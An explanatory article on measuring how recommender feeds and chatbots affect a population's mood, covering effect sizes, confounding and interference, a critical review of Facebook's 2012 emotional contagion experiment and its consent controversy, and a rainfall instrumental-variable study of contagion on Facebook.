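# Measuring how AI systems and recommender feeds affect the mood of whole populations

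## What a shift in a population's mood is, and how mood is measured

Recommender feeds and chatbots are the AI systems that most people encounter every day. A recommender feed, such as those on Instagram and TikTok, shows each user posts or videos that software has selected and ordered for them. A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, answers in conversation. Both can please, bore, comfort or upset the person using them. Since about 2012, researchers have also tried to measure whether these systems change the mood of whole populations, such as whether a country or an age group feels slightly better or worse because a particular system is in use.

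Small shifts in mood could matter because these systems have so many users. Meta's apps averaged 3.64 billion daily users in the third quarter of 2026, though that count includes WhatsApp and Messenger, which are mainly for private messages (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). OpenAI says it has more than 1 billion active users (AFP, 2026, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*). A system of that size may change each person's mood too little for anyone to notice, yet still increase the number of people in serious distress by a million. The number may also not rise at all, and the two cases look much alike from outside. Meta has already reached an $18 billion settlement with 48 US states, in August 2026, over the effects of social media on teenagers' mental health.

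### Expression, feeling and symptoms

Psychologists use the word *affect* for how a person feels, including both short emotions and moods that last for weeks. Researchers cannot observe affect directly, so they look at what people write, how they answer questions about their feelings, or what symptoms they report. Studies often do not distinguish between these measures and call them all "mood".

Emotional expression is the emotion in a person's words. The oldest way to score it by computer is to count words from a fixed list. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) counted a Facebook post as positive if it contained at least one positive word. By that rule, "not a good day" is a positive post. A language classifier, a model that learns from texts people have labelled by hand, can account for the "not". It would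 probably also mark "I can't stop crying today" as sad, although the sentence contains no word for sadness. Both methods score only the text, and a person may write cheerfully for an audience while feeling wretched.

Researchers can measure mood by asking people to recall how they felt over a period or by asking them repeatedly how they feel now. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, asked people "how much of the time during the past four weeks" they had felt happy, with five answers from "All of the time" to "Never", and then asked the same about feeling depressed and anxious. These answers depend on people's memory of four whole weeks. In an earlier Facebook trial, whose results appear in Sunstein (2026), *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, researchers sent participants text messages asking,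 among other things, how happy they felt at that moment. Repeated questions like these capture brief emotions that a monthly question would obscure, but they interrupt people.

Clinical symptoms are narrower than mood, and a common instrument for measuring them is the Kessler-6 (K6), which has six questions about distress. One asks how often the respondent felt "so sad or depressed that nothing could cheer you up". Researchers add up the answers and classify everyone past a cutoff, often 13 points out of 24, as severely distressed. Such questionnaires only screen for illness; a diagnosis requires a clinical interview, and the two results can differ widely. *Distribution of psychological distress is stable in recent decades* cites a sensitivity of 0.34 for the K6 at that cutoff, which means it identifies about one in three of the people it should.

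The three outcomes overlap, since the word "depressed" appears in tweets, mood surveys and symptom scales. But a feed could make people write more angrily without making them feel worse, or make millions of people a little sadder without making anyone ill, so a result about one outcome is at best weak evidence about the others.

### The standard deviation as a unit

Researchers can't directly compare a change in the percentage of positive words with a change in happiness rated on a five-point scale. To put both on a common scale, they divide each change by the standard deviation (SD) of that measure, which describes how much people's scores differ from one another. If scores follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, about two thirds of people score within one SD of the average.

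The conversion by Allcott and colleagues is typical. They coded the five answers from 0 to 4, rescaled each question so that the comparison group had an average of zero and an SD of one, flipped the signs for depression and anxiety so that higher always meant better, averaged the three questions and rescaled the result again. People who left Facebook for longer scored 0.060 SD higher on this index, which would move a user from the middle of the population to the 52.4th percentile. On the happiness question alone, the gain was 0.053 of a step, equivalent to about 5 people in 100 giving an answer one step happier and the other 95 not changing their answers.

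Reporting effects in SDs makes studies only partly comparable. The same change in raw answers equals more SDs in a group whose answers are very similar than in one whose answers vary widely. And a shift of 0.02 SD in the share of positive words does not show that happiness shifted by 0.02 SD.

### Separating a system's effect from everything else

Heavy users of a feed can be unhappier than light users even if the feed isn't the cause. In the World Happiness Report (2026), Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch describe a study of 10,904 British 14-year-olds. Those who spent five or more hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet criteria for depression as those who spent less than one. Social media may be the cause, but unhappy teenagers may also go online to escape, or trouble at home may both make them unhappy and lead them to spend long evenings on their phones. The last possibility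 is *confounding*, in which a third factor affects both use of the system and mood, producing a misleading association between them. Haidt and Rausch believe the harm is real and large, but they accept that studies of this kind cannot establish cause on their own.

Researchers can try to adjust for the third factors they have measured, or follow the same people over time. Allcott and colleagues tested both methods on their own data by comparing the estimates with the result of their experiment. The estimates differed from the experimental result in unpredictable directions, and sometimes had the wrong sign.

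A randomised experiment assigns people to conditions by chance. The groups then differ in home life, temperament and other unmeasured factors only by luck, and these differences tend to shrink as the groups grow, though they don't disappear. In the Facebook trial, with nearly 20,000 people, the group assigned to the longer break happened to start in a significantly worse emotional state, and the researchers had to adjust for it.

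*Self-selection* is a separate problem, and randomisation solves only part of it. People choose whether to use a system, which is one reason users and non-users differ. They also choose whether to join a study. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users to the trial, and fewer than 1% completed it. Random assignment makes the comparison fair among those who took part, but whether the result holds for everyone else is a matter of judgement. Statistical weights can make the sample resemble Facebook's users in education or politics, but they can't correct for traits nobody recorded, such as already wanting to quit.

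Researchers often cannot run an experiment, because the company will not allow it or the system has already reached everyone. They then look for a *natural experiment*, an event outside their control that changes exposure for some people and not others, almost as if by chance. For instance, a service may open in one city a year before another. The comparison is reliable only to the extent that the timing is unrelated to other causes of mood. If the company opened first in richer cities, wealth is again a confounder.

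### One user or everyone

Comparing treated users with a comparison group assumes that one person's treatment doesn't affect other people's moods. On a social network it often does. This effect of one person's treatment on another person's outcome is called *interference*. If a change to the feed makes some users gloomier, they may write gloomier posts, which their friends in the comparison group will read. The comparison group's mood then falls too, so the measured difference understates the harm.

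Interference also means that "the effect of the system" has two meanings. Write Y(a, b) for a person's average mood, where a is 1 if that person uses the system and 0 if not, and b is 1 if everyone else uses it and 0 if nobody else does. A trial in which a few people quit an established platform estimates Y(1,1) − Y(0,1). A regulator who wonders what the platform has done to the country wants Y(1,1) − Y(0,0), which is a longer sum:

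Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = [Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)] + [Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)]

The last bracket is the change in mood of someone who never uses the app when everyone around them starts using it. Their friends might stop phoning, or make evening plans on the app, where the non-user can't see them. Suppose, for illustration, that a person's own use lowers their mood by 0.05 SD and other people's use lowers it by another 0.10 SD. The platform then lowers mood by 0.15 SD, but even a flawless trial of individual quitting would measure only a third of that. The last bracket could also be positive, if cheerful users are better company, in which case the trial would make the platform look worse than it is.

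There is some evidence on whether the effect is positive or negative. Sunstein discusses a study of US college students who would demand a substantial sum to give up Instagram or TikTok by themselves, though many would pay to be rid of the platforms if others in their community gave them up too. Sunstein concludes that the platforms make people who don't use them worse off. That seems a fair reading, but what people would pay doesn't measure how they feel, and Sunstein himself doubts that answers about payment are a good guide to how free services affect wellbeing.

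The distinction matters most when someone applies a trial's result to a whole population. A critic on the blog Replication Index objects that Haidt took the effect of a two-week reduction in social media use among college students and inferred that clinical depression across the population would fall by roughly a third. The students cut down while their peers stayed online, so the trial did not test what happens when everyone cuts down together. The true figure could be larger or smaller than Haidt's.

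The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out in *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985) that if everyone in a population has the same exposure to a cause of disease, comparisons within that population will fail to find the cause. They will only find the people who are most susceptible to it. Once a feed has reached nearly everyone, a study of who became depressed may find links to family history and poverty but not to the feed.

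### What a small shift does at the cutoff

If a population's mood follows a normal distribution and 10% of people fall below a distress cutoff, that cutoff lies 1.28 SD below the average. If everyone's mood then drops by 0.06 SD, the cutoff is only 1.22 SD below the new average, and about 11.1% of people fall below it. In a population of 100 million, that is 1.1 million more people in distress, from a change that no individual would be likely to notice. The proportional increase is larger for rarer conditions. If 1% of people fell below a cutoff before the shift, about 1.17% would fall below it afterwards, an increase of about a sixth.

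The arithmetic depends on the whole distribution moving together, as Rose believed it does in populations. Anderson, Huppert and Rose (1993), in *Normality, deviance and minor psychiatric morbidity in the community*, divided 6,317 people in a British survey into groups and found that a group's average distress score was closely related to the share of its members above the threshold. Whittington and Huppert (1996), in *Changes in the prevalence of psychiatric disorder in a community*, followed a general population sample for seven years and found the same link over time. A one-point fall in the average score on a 30-item questionnaire went with a 6% fall in the prevalence of disorder. Part of this link is automatic, because the average includes the people above the threshold. Neither study tested whether deliberately changing the average would change the share of people above the threshold.

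*Distribution of psychological distress is stable in recent decades* reports that distress scores in the US population follow an exponential curve rather than a bell curve, with many people reporting little distress and progressively fewer reporting more. Recalculating the example with an exponential curve puts about 10.6% of people past the cutoff if everyone's distress rises by the same amount, and about 11.4% if each person's distress rises in proportion to its current level, with the same shift in the average. The example is therefore little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate.

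For comparison, *Mental Health in Australia* reports that the share of working-age Australians with high or very high distress rose from 13.2% in 2001 to 14.8% in 2017/18, an increase of 1.6 percentage points from all causes over about sixteen years. An effect the size of the one in the worked example would account for most of such a rise, but no one could identify it from the national figure alone.

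### When the average misleads

The same Australian surveys suggest that the distribution of distress changed shape as it shifted, with the far end moving more than the middle. If distress had followed a normal distribution and everyone had moved equally, the rise from 13.2% to 14.8% would imply a shift of about 0.07 SD, but the rise in very high distress from 3.8% to 5.1% would imply about 0.14 SD. Among women aged 55 to 64, very high distress rose from 3.5% to 7.2%.

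*How is the distribution of psychological distress changing over time* describes a different pattern, polarisation, in two British birth cohorts. Between the ages of 42 and 50, the share of people with no symptoms and the share with many symptoms both rose. Such a change can leave the average almost the same. An average can also track one end of a distribution much better than the other. Razak, Subramanian and colleagues (2018), in *Association between population mean and distribution of deviance in demographic surveys*, compared women in 65 countries and found that a country's average body mass index accounted for 98% of the variation in how many were overweight, but only 38% of the variation in how many were severely undernourished.

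The worry with a feed or a chatbot is that it could strongly affect a few people while barely changing the average. An average drop of 0.01 SD could mean that everyone's mood fell by 0.01 SD, or that it fell by 0.5 SD for 2% of users and didn't change for the rest (0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01). Half an SD is a large change. Allcott and colleagues cite a review of 419 trials in which psychological interventions, such as therapy or mindfulness training, improved wellbeing by an average of 0.27 SD.

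With the same population of 100 million, normal curve and 10% cutoff as before, the uniform drop pushes about 176,000 more people into distress. The drop concentrated in 2% of people pushes about 234,000 into distress if they are ordinary users. If they started out 1 SD below everyone else, which is plausible for people who rely on a chatbot because they are lonely, the figure is close to 400,000. The average drop is 0.01 SD in all three cases, so a trial that reports only the average can't distinguish them.

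If the 2% are ordinary users, a concentrated effect of this size widens the standard deviation of the whole population's scores by about 0.25%, which is far too little to see in most surveys. The practical way to find the effect is to guess in advance who the 2% might be, perhaps the youngest users, the heaviest users or those already depressed, and to recruit enough of them to measure separately.

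## Facebook's 2012 emotional contagion experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook filtered the feeds of several hundred thousand users to see whether the emotion in their friends' posts affected the emotion in their own. The results appeared in June 2014 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), in a paper by Adam Kramer, a data scientist at Facebook, and Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, who were at Cornell University when the experiment ran.

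The researchers were looking for *emotional contagion*, in which one person's expressed emotion changes another person's emotion. Laboratory studies had found it between people who meet face to face, but psychologists disagreed about whether written words were enough. According to PressThink's *Why do they give us tenure?* (2014), which describes a talk by Hancock, Facebook wanted to check the common claim that friends' good news, such as a new job or a wedding, makes people feel worse about their own lives. Seeing fewer happy posts should make people gloomier if emotions are contagious, but should cheer them up if happy posts cause envy.

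### What Facebook changed

Facebook's News Feed already showed each user only a selection of their friends' posts. For the experiment, the researchers randomly chose 689,003 people who used Facebook in English. From 11 to 18 January, software checked their friends' posts against the word lists of Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a text-analysis program, without any researcher reading the posts. A post counted as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from the corresponding list.

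Two experiments ran in parallel, one filtering out positive posts and the other negative posts. Neither added posts to anyone's feed. Each time a user opened the feed, each post of the relevant kind had a chance of being left out, which was fixed for each user at between 10% and 90% based on their ID number. An omitted post could appear the next time the user opened the feed, and it stayed on the friend's own page.

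Filtering posts also shrinks the feed, which might affect people whatever the posts contain. Positive words appeared in 46.8% of posts and negative words in 22.4%, so removing 10% of positive posts cut the feed by 4.68%, while removing 10% of negative posts cut it by 2.24%. Each experiment therefore needed its own control group, for which the software removed a matching share of posts at random. Each of the four groups had about 155,000 people who posted at least once that week. The groups had not differed in how emotionally they wrote the week before.

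Kramer later wrote, in a public post that SmartCompany reprinted, that the team had only "very minimally" demoted a small percentage of content. But someone at the top of the range lost 90% of positive posts at each viewing, or about 42% of the feed. Galen Panger, who reassessed the experiment in a 2016 journal article, points out that the paper does not give the average share removed. If the chances of removal were evenly spread between 10% and 90%, the average user in the positive experiment lost about 23% of the feed.

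### Four small effects

The researchers calculated the percentages of positive and negative words in each person's own status updates. They compared each filtered group with its control group, giving more weight to people who had more posts filtered out of their feeds.

| Posts filtered out | Words counted | Change (percentage points) | Words per person that week | Printed effect size (SD) | Effect size recalculated from t |
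|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| Positive | Negative | +0.04 | +0.08 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| Negative | Negative | −0.07 | −0.14 | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| Negative | Positive | +0.06 | +0.12 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

All four changes were in the direction expected from emotional contagion, and all were tiny. Participants wrote about 122 million words, or roughly 200 each, so a fall of 0.1 percentage points is about one fifth of a word per person over the week. Yarkoni's *In defense of In Defense of Facebook* compares the largest effects to a treatment that raises the average height of American men by a twentieth of an inch.

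The last column of the table is recalculated from the published t values, which measure each difference relative to its margin of error. For two groups of equal size, the effect size in standard deviations is roughly 2t/√df, where df is close to the number of people compared. The rise in negative words has a t of 2.71 with about 310,000 people, which gives 5.42/557, or 0.01. The paper prints 0.001. The same formula reproduces the other three printed values, so the 0.001 is probably a misplaced decimal point. The paper's conclusion repeats the figure in arguing that even an effect of 0.001 would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook in early 2013.

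The paper also appears to misstate a P value. It gives P < 0.003 for the rise in positive words when the software cut negative posts, but the t of 2.19 corresponds to a P of about 0.03. If filtering had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time. Because this was one of four tests, the result is weak evidence of an effect.

Users also wrote less. Compared with their control groups, those who saw fewer positive posts wrote 3.3% fewer words, and those who saw fewer negative posts wrote 0.3% fewer. On 200 words, the larger drop is six or seven words, about thirty times the change in positive words. The researchers tested these drops with a Poisson regression, which in its basic form treats every word as a separate event, even though talkative people each contribute many words. If the standard deviation of people's weekly word counts was about equal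 to the mean, chance could easily explain the 0.3% drop but not the 3.3% drop. The 3.3% drop may be the more important finding for a company that wants its users to post, and it is a reason to keep positive posts in the feed regardless of their effect on mood.

### Did feelings change, or only words?

Kramer and colleagues conclude that friends' emotions on Facebook "influence our own moods". But they measured only the words in users' posts, which can change for reasons other than mood.

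People may simply copy the tone of what they have just read. The authors accept that imitation could explain part of the result, but they argue that it can't explain why people who saw fewer negative posts wrote more positive words, since the experiment gave them no extra positive posts to copy. Panger replies that the feed had still become more positive. Of all posts, 46.8% were positive and 22.4% were negative, which leaves 30.8% neutral if none was both. If the software drops half the negative posts, the positive share rises to 52.7%, while it stays at 46.8% in the control group, which lost posts at random. Someone who copied the overall tone of the feed would therefore write more positively.

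Some posts contain both positive and negative words, though, and Kramer told Panger in 2015 that he did not know how many. If they made up more than about 10.5% of all posts, cutting negative posts would have removed so many positive ones that the feed became less positive, and Panger's argument would fail. An overlap of 10.5% is what we would expect if positive and negative words occurred independently (0.468 × 0.224). Long posts have room for both, so the true figure could easily be higher. Facebook could have settled the matter by counting the posts that contained both. In any case, the study's evidence against imitation is the effect with a P value of about 0.03.

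People might also have reacted to their friends' news rather than the emotion in it. The authors reason that bad news usually provokes a stronger response than good news, so if people were reacting to news, cutting negative posts should have had a larger effect than cutting positive ones. They found no such difference. But positive posts were twice as common, so cutting the same percentage removed about twice as many of them. Removing a negative post therefore had about twice the effect of removing a positive one, which is what the authors would have expected if people were reacting to news.

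Yarkoni suspects that much of the effect came from politeness. Someone planning to post about a wonderful day at the beach might see that an acquaintance's father has just died and decide not to, without feeling any sadder. It would take very few such decisions to change the average by a fifth of a word. The authors' arguments against imitation don't rule this out, because people who adjust what they write to the mood of other people's posts may well write more cheerfully when they see less bad news.

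People may even post happier words when they feel worse. *Emotion in Social Media* (Panger, 2017) describes research by Krasnova and colleagues, who found that people who felt envy while browsing Facebook were more likely to post flattering photos and updates of their own. Happy posts would then lead to more happy posts by making readers feel worse. Kramer and colleagues presented their result as evidence against the envy theory. In 2014, Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, wrote that the company's own research indicated that people "respond positively to positive posts from their friends". The experiment is weak evidence for that claim, because envious people have good reason to hide their envy from their friends.

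Most of the change in people's wording probably did not come from a change in their mood. Kramer and colleagues defend word counting on the ground that LIWC scores correlate with self-reported and physiological measures of wellbeing. But when Panger repeatedly asked 344 Facebook users over a week how they felt, the LIWC scores of their posts had a correlation of only 0.09 with how positive they felt, too weak to distinguish from zero. If 0.09 is right and filtering changed people's words only by changing their mood, a change of 0.02 SD in their words would require a change of about 0.2 SD in their mood (0.02/0.09). In the trial by Allcott and colleagues, leaving Facebook altogether improved people's emotional state by only 0.06 SD, and a week of partial filtering is unlikely to have done more than three times as much. This calculation is rough because mood reports are noisy, and noise lowers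 the correlation.

The experiment also left out everyone who wrote nothing. The published statistics cover about 620,600 people, some 68,000 fewer than the full sample, and the missing people would include anyone who felt too low to post that week. Even for people who did post, writing was a small part of using Facebook. Panger cites a 2011 study in which the typical participant loaded News Feed nearly 800 times in a month and posted fewer than 50 times.

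Panger's own participants also reported how they felt while browsing Facebook. Their posts were more positive than their daily lives, but they felt less positive while browsing than at other times, by 0.09 of a point on a seven-point scale. Contagion predicts the opposite, but this is only weak evidence against it, because people often pick up their phones when they are tired or bored, and browsing Facebook felt no less positive than other uses of a phone or computer. Asking some of Facebook's participants how they felt during the week of the experiment would have been a better test. Panger suggests doing this through phone notifications.

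### The dispute over consent

The paper caused an outcry at the end of June 2014. *Emotional Contagion*, a chapter in the textbook *Bit by Bit*, says the two main complaints were that participants had agreed only to Facebook's standard terms of service and that nobody outside the company had meaningfully reviewed the ethics. The authors had written that users gave informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they joined.

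At US universities, review boards check research on people before it begins. Cornell's board decided that it didn't need to review this experiment, because Facebook had conducted it independently and Hancock had access only to the results. The Laboratorium's *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014) compares Cornell's account with others that don't fit it well. Cornell said that Hancock and Guillory took part in initial discussions, analysed results and helped write the paper, but the paper credits all three authors with designing the research and Kramer alone with analysing the data. Susan Fiske, who edited the paper for PNAS, told a journalist that the authors had reported approval from their university's board and that she hadn't thought it was the journal's place to second-guess the board. Apparently, no one outside Facebook had assessed the risk to users before the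 experiment.

In July 2014, PNAS published an Editorial Expression of Concern, a formal warning to readers that stops short of retraction. Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, wrote that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, the federal rules on human research, but that its data collection "may have involved practices that were not fully consistent with" informed consent and the chance to opt out. A correction published alongside it dealt only with Guillory's affiliation and left the statistical errors in place.

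Kramer responded in a Facebook post, saying that the team cared about the service's emotional impact and had worried that friends' negativity might make people avoid Facebook. He apologised for the way the paper described the research and for any anxiety it had caused. He also understated the effect by describing it as the minimum that statistics could detect. The largest effect had a t-statistic of 5.63, and about 2 is enough for conventional significance.

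Yarkoni defended the experiment. US rules allow a review board to waive consent if a study poses minimal risk and could not practicably be done without the waiver. Yarkoni thought many boards would have granted one here, though probably with a requirement to inform participants afterwards. Hancock had also considered the risk minimal, reasoning that Facebook's algorithm altered feeds all the time, and far more drastically.

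Many users had no idea that Facebook manipulated their feeds. *MSR Faculty Summit 2014 Ethics Panel Recap* (Gray, 2014) transcribes a panel discussion in which Hancock described a couple of hundred emails from around the world, many from Facebook users furious that anyone had manipulated their feed. He had come to think that the study violated people's sense of autonomy, and by October he was saying that he would not do it again.

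The claim of minimal risk also depends on averages. *Beyond the EULA* (2017) reports the objection that the scale of such an experiment can hide harm to individuals. Kramer and colleagues published no separate results for people who were already depressed.

### What happened to company experiments

Yarkoni explains that under US rules, an experiment counts as research only if its purpose is to contribute to general knowledge. If Facebook had run the same test and kept the results to itself, nobody could have accused it of research misconduct. Yarkoni predicted that companies would therefore publish less. A group of ethicists led by Michelle Meyer similarly warned in *Nature* of a "chilling effect on valuable research", as IU McKinney School of Law reported.

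It is hard to tell whether this happened, because outsiders can't count the experiments that companies keep private. Facebook did set up an internal ethics review, which *Beyond the EULA* criticises for paying little attention to the impact on participants and aiming mostly to maximise the benefit to Facebook. *Untangling research and practice* argues that the debate about review boards and consent forms missed what had upset people, including Facebook's everyday practices. It also argues that the same ethical standards should apply to a company's research and its ordinary business.

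Meta has since taken part in published experiments, including the deactivation trial, in which people chose whether to participate. Asking for consent reintroduces self-selection, which the 2012 experiment avoided because nobody could refuse.

### Attempts to repeat the result

No one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment. *Manipulating emotions for ground truth emotion analysis* (2020) describes the original as the only known attempt to manipulate people's mood and measure the result in their later language. *Digital emotional regulation paradox* (2025) says later research has replicated the effects "across various platforms and populations", but this is true only if "replicated" is used loosely to include studies that observed people without changing what they saw.

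In *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, Ferrara and Yang (2015) avoided manipulating anyone's feed because of the ethical concerns. They followed a random sample of Twitter users for a week in September 2014 and compared the tweets users were exposed to with the ones they then wrote. The emotional tone tended to match, more so for some users than for others. They used a statistical baseline to discount some confounding, but people who follow one another also tend to watch the same matches and worry about the same news, so their tone can match without contagion. The 2020 review *Digital Emotion Contagion* calls for more work on when contagion is likely to be strong, weak or nonexistent.

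Researchers may no longer be able to repeat the 2012 experiment exactly. Munger argues in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that Facebook and Instagram have changed too much since 2020 for anyone to repeat the experiments Meta ran that year. The News Feed has changed even more since 2012, when it consisted largely of updates from friends.

Repeating the experiment would also not show what happens when everyone's feed changes at once. Kramer said about one in 2,500 users were affected, so nearly all of their friends were outside the experiment, which protected the comparison from interference. But if Facebook filtered every feed, users would send slightly altered posts to friends whose own posts had also changed, and the effects could build up. To estimate that, researchers need to follow an emotion from one user to the next. Coviello, Sohn and colleagues tried to do this using rainfall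 data in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (2014).

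## Rainfall as a natural experiment on Facebook

Tracing how emotions spread between Facebook users is hard because friends would write in similar moods even if they didn't influence each other.

### Why friends' moods match anyway

*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) uses the parental question about jumping off a bridge because a friend did to show that friends can act alike for different reasons. Ian might jump after Joey because Joey's example inspired him, which is contagion. They might instead have become friends because both enjoy jumping off bridges, or thrills in general. Or the bridge might be collapsing, so that jumping is sensible for both of them.

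Similar people tend to become friends, which is called *homophily*. On Facebook, this would mean that gloomy people have gloomy friends. A shared event, such as a lost football match, could also make friends gloomy at the same time.

Joey's behaviour yesterday is a clue to his hidden traits, such as a taste for danger. Because friends tend to be similar, it is also a clue to the traits of his friend Ian, which help predict what Ian does today. Joey's behaviour can therefore help predict Ian's even if Joey has no effect on him. Shalizi and Thomas prove that with hidden traits like these, observational data can't separate influence from similarity without strong extra assumptions.

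The Twitter study by Ferrara and Yang has this weakness. Their baseline was a *null model* of what timelines would look like without contagion. For each tweet by one of their 3,800 users, they collected everything that the accounts the user followed had posted in the previous hour. They then pooled all these posts and drew random timelines from the pool. In the pool, 17.29% of tweets were negative, compared with 21.63% in the real timelines that preceded a negative tweet, a difference of 4.34 percentage points. Positive tweets followed timelines that were 4.50 points more positive than the pool.

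The pool mixes everyone together, so it removes homophily as well as contagion. Suppose that half of users belong to circles where 26% of tweets are negative, the other half to circles where 8.6% are, and nobody influences anybody. Most negative tweets then come from the more negative circles, so the average timeline before a negative tweet is 21.7% negative, against 17.3% overall. Ferrara and Yang found the same gap. They accept that pure homophily could produce their result, though they think a mixture of homophily and contagion is more realistic. They also had to assume that users read everything posted in that hour.

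Drawing each random timeline from the same user's other hours would control for lasting differences between social circles, but not for shared events. Stricter null models can remove much of the apparent contagion. *Dose–response functions and surrogate models for exploring social contagion* tracked gym visits among 619 university students and found that personal habits, group-wide patterns and the number of contacts were enough to explain what had looked like one student influencing another.

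Better measurement of emotion doesn't solve the problem either. In *Interplay between Emotional Dynamics and Network Structure on the Social Media Vent*, Takahashi and Tsugawa (2026) used a similar pooled null model on a platform where users label their own emotions. Labels such as "hopeful" were 1.6 times as common as expected in timelines just before a user chose a label of the same kind. The users whose labels most often matched their timelines were also far more likely than chance to follow one another. Contagion could explain these results, but so could tight circles of users that each keep to one mood.

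### Using rain as an instrument

Coviello and colleagues used rain as a substitute for an experiment that changes some users' moods at random and tracks their friends. Rain makes people write slightly gloomier posts, and a user's friends can't cause rain. If it rains in Seattle and Seattle users' friends in dry Phoenix start to write gloomier posts, the posts from Seattle may be the reason. Homophily can't explain such a change, because friends don't become more alike when it rains.

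Economists call rain in this role an *instrumental variable*, or instrument, which is an outside influence that affects the outcome only through the cause under study. *Exercise contagion in a global social network* (Aral and Nicolaides, 2017) illustrates the idea with the American draft lottery. People with poor wage prospects were more likely to choose military service, so comparing veterans' pay with everyone else's is misleading. But chance decided the lottery numbers, so if pay differs between people with different numbers, military service is the likely reason.

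The calculation has two stages, which in simplified form are:

F̂ = a + b·R

P = c + γ·F̂

Here R is the rainfall in the friends' cities. The first stage estimates b, the effect of that rain on the share of the friends' posts that are positive, and uses it to predict that share, F̂. The second stage estimates how P, the share of positive posts in a dry city, changes with F̂. A football match that cheers up both cities affects the friends' actual posts but not F̂. The multiplier γ (gamma) is in effect the change in the dry city's posts divided by the change in the friends' posts when rain falls only on the friends. The full equations also adjust for each city and each date, since some cities are always more cheerful and people are more cheerful at Christmas.

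### What happened when it rained

The data covered English-speaking users in the 100 largest US cities over 1,180 days, from January 2009 to March 2012. Coviello and colleagues scored posts with the same word lists as the 2012 feed experiment and averaged the results by city and day.

A rainy day cut the number of positive posts by 1.19% and raised the number of negative posts by 1.16%. Baylis, Obradovich and colleagues (2018), in *Weather impacts expressed sentiment*, reused the Facebook data and reported that 41% of posts were positive on average, so the loss is about half a positive post in every hundred posts. An instrument with such a small effect can still be useful if researchers have enough data to measure the effect precisely.

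The second stage gave much larger numbers:

| One extra post by a user | Change in friends' positive posts (95% interval) | Change in friends' negative posts (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | +1.75 (1.51 to 1.99) | −1.80 (1.27 to 2.33) |
| Negative | −1.26 (0.81 to 1.70) | +1.29 (1.19 to 1.38) |

For New York, Coviello and colleagues estimated that a rainy day produced about 1,500 extra negative posts in the city and about 700 more by their friends elsewhere. If 1,500 posts are an increase of 1.16%, New Yorkers wrote roughly 130,000 negative posts on an ordinary day. The 700 is lower than one might expect from the multiplier of 1.29 because it excludes friends who also live in New York. The same rain falls on everyone in the city, so the method can't measure how New Yorkers affect one another.

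The four multipliers are closer to one finding expressed in four ways than to four separate findings. Rain changes friends' positive and negative posts at the same time, and with a single instrument researchers can't tell which change affected the people in the dry city. Each multiplier is calculated as if only one of the changes had an effect. The published numbers fit this reading. If all four multipliers are ratios of the same few changes, 1.75 × 1.29 should match 1.80 × 1.26, and the products are 2.26 and 2.27. Adding the 1.75 and the 1.80 together would therefore be a mistake. The conclusion that positive posts are more contagious than negative ones is also weaker than it looks, since it assumes that each kind of post works alone.

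The effect sizes are also hard to take literally. If one positive post leads to 1.75 more among friends, and each of those leads to 1.75 more among their friends, the third round alone brings more than five posts, and each later round brings more. Moods on Facebook don't keep growing like this. Perhaps the influence fades quickly after the first round, the estimate already includes several rounds, or the estimate is too high.

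James Fowler, who co-wrote the study, thought by contrast that it probably understated how much emotion spreads, because a bit of bad weather isn't the worst thing that can happen (MPR News, *When weather turns foul, so do moods online*, 2014). Stronger emotions may well spread further, but the multiplier is measured per post, so a mild cause doesn't by itself make it smaller.

### Other ways for rain to reach a dry city

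The natural experiment depends on the assumption that rain in one city affects people in a dry city only through their friends' posts. Economists call this the *exclusion restriction*. Researchers can't prove it from the data and can only look for ways it might fail.

The obvious problem is that nearby cities share weather, so Coviello and colleagues used only days when the city they were studying was dry. They also ran a placebo test, checking whether friends' *future* weather predicted today's posts. Future weather should predict posts only if some hidden pattern links the cities, and the effect was not significant in any of the four models.

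Dry days can still be cloudy, though. In the same Facebook data, Baylis and colleagues found that heavy cloud cut the share of positive posts by 0.2 percentage points, about two fifths of the effect of rain. If dry cities near the rain are cloudier than usual, some of their drop in mood comes from their own clouds. The placebo test should have partly revealed this error, because weather moves between cities, and Chicago's weather today is correlated with Boston's tomorrow.

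Aral and Nicolaides used a stricter design. They studied about 1.1 million runners whose devices automatically shared each run with their friends, and included only pairs of friends in places with uncorrelated weather. When friends ran an extra kilometre, a runner went about 0.3 km further. Ordinary regressions, which compare friends without using the weather as an instrument, overstated the influence by 72% to 81%. This is good evidence that using the weather removes a lot of the similarity between friends that could be mistaken for influence. Their multiplier is also well below one, although people may copy runs less readily than moods.

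Or people in dry cities may just have been joining a conversation about the weather. Coviello and colleagues adjusted for how often people posted about weather, and the multipliers barely changed, but the team didn't rerun the analysis without those posts. Baylis and colleagues couldn't do so later because they no longer had the raw Facebook posts. When they removed posts about weather from their Twitter data, the effect of freezing days on positive posts shrank to 84% of its original size. So most of the effect of weather on wording probably doesn't come from people discussing the weather. But a storm in New York also delays flights and postpones baseball games, which can annoy people in Chicago whatever their friends write, and a list of weather words would miss many of those complaints.

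Rain has become a popular instrument in social science, which is a reason for suspicion. In *Rain, Rain, Go Away*, Mellon (2025) reviewed 289 studies and found 194 variables that researchers had linked to weather. Rain could affect an outcome through any of them, and Mellon shows that many of these links are strong enough to overturn published results. The Facebook study is safer than most because such a link matters only if it carries the effect of rain to another city. Some links could do this. For instance, rain may keep people at home, where they have more time to phone and message friends in other cities.

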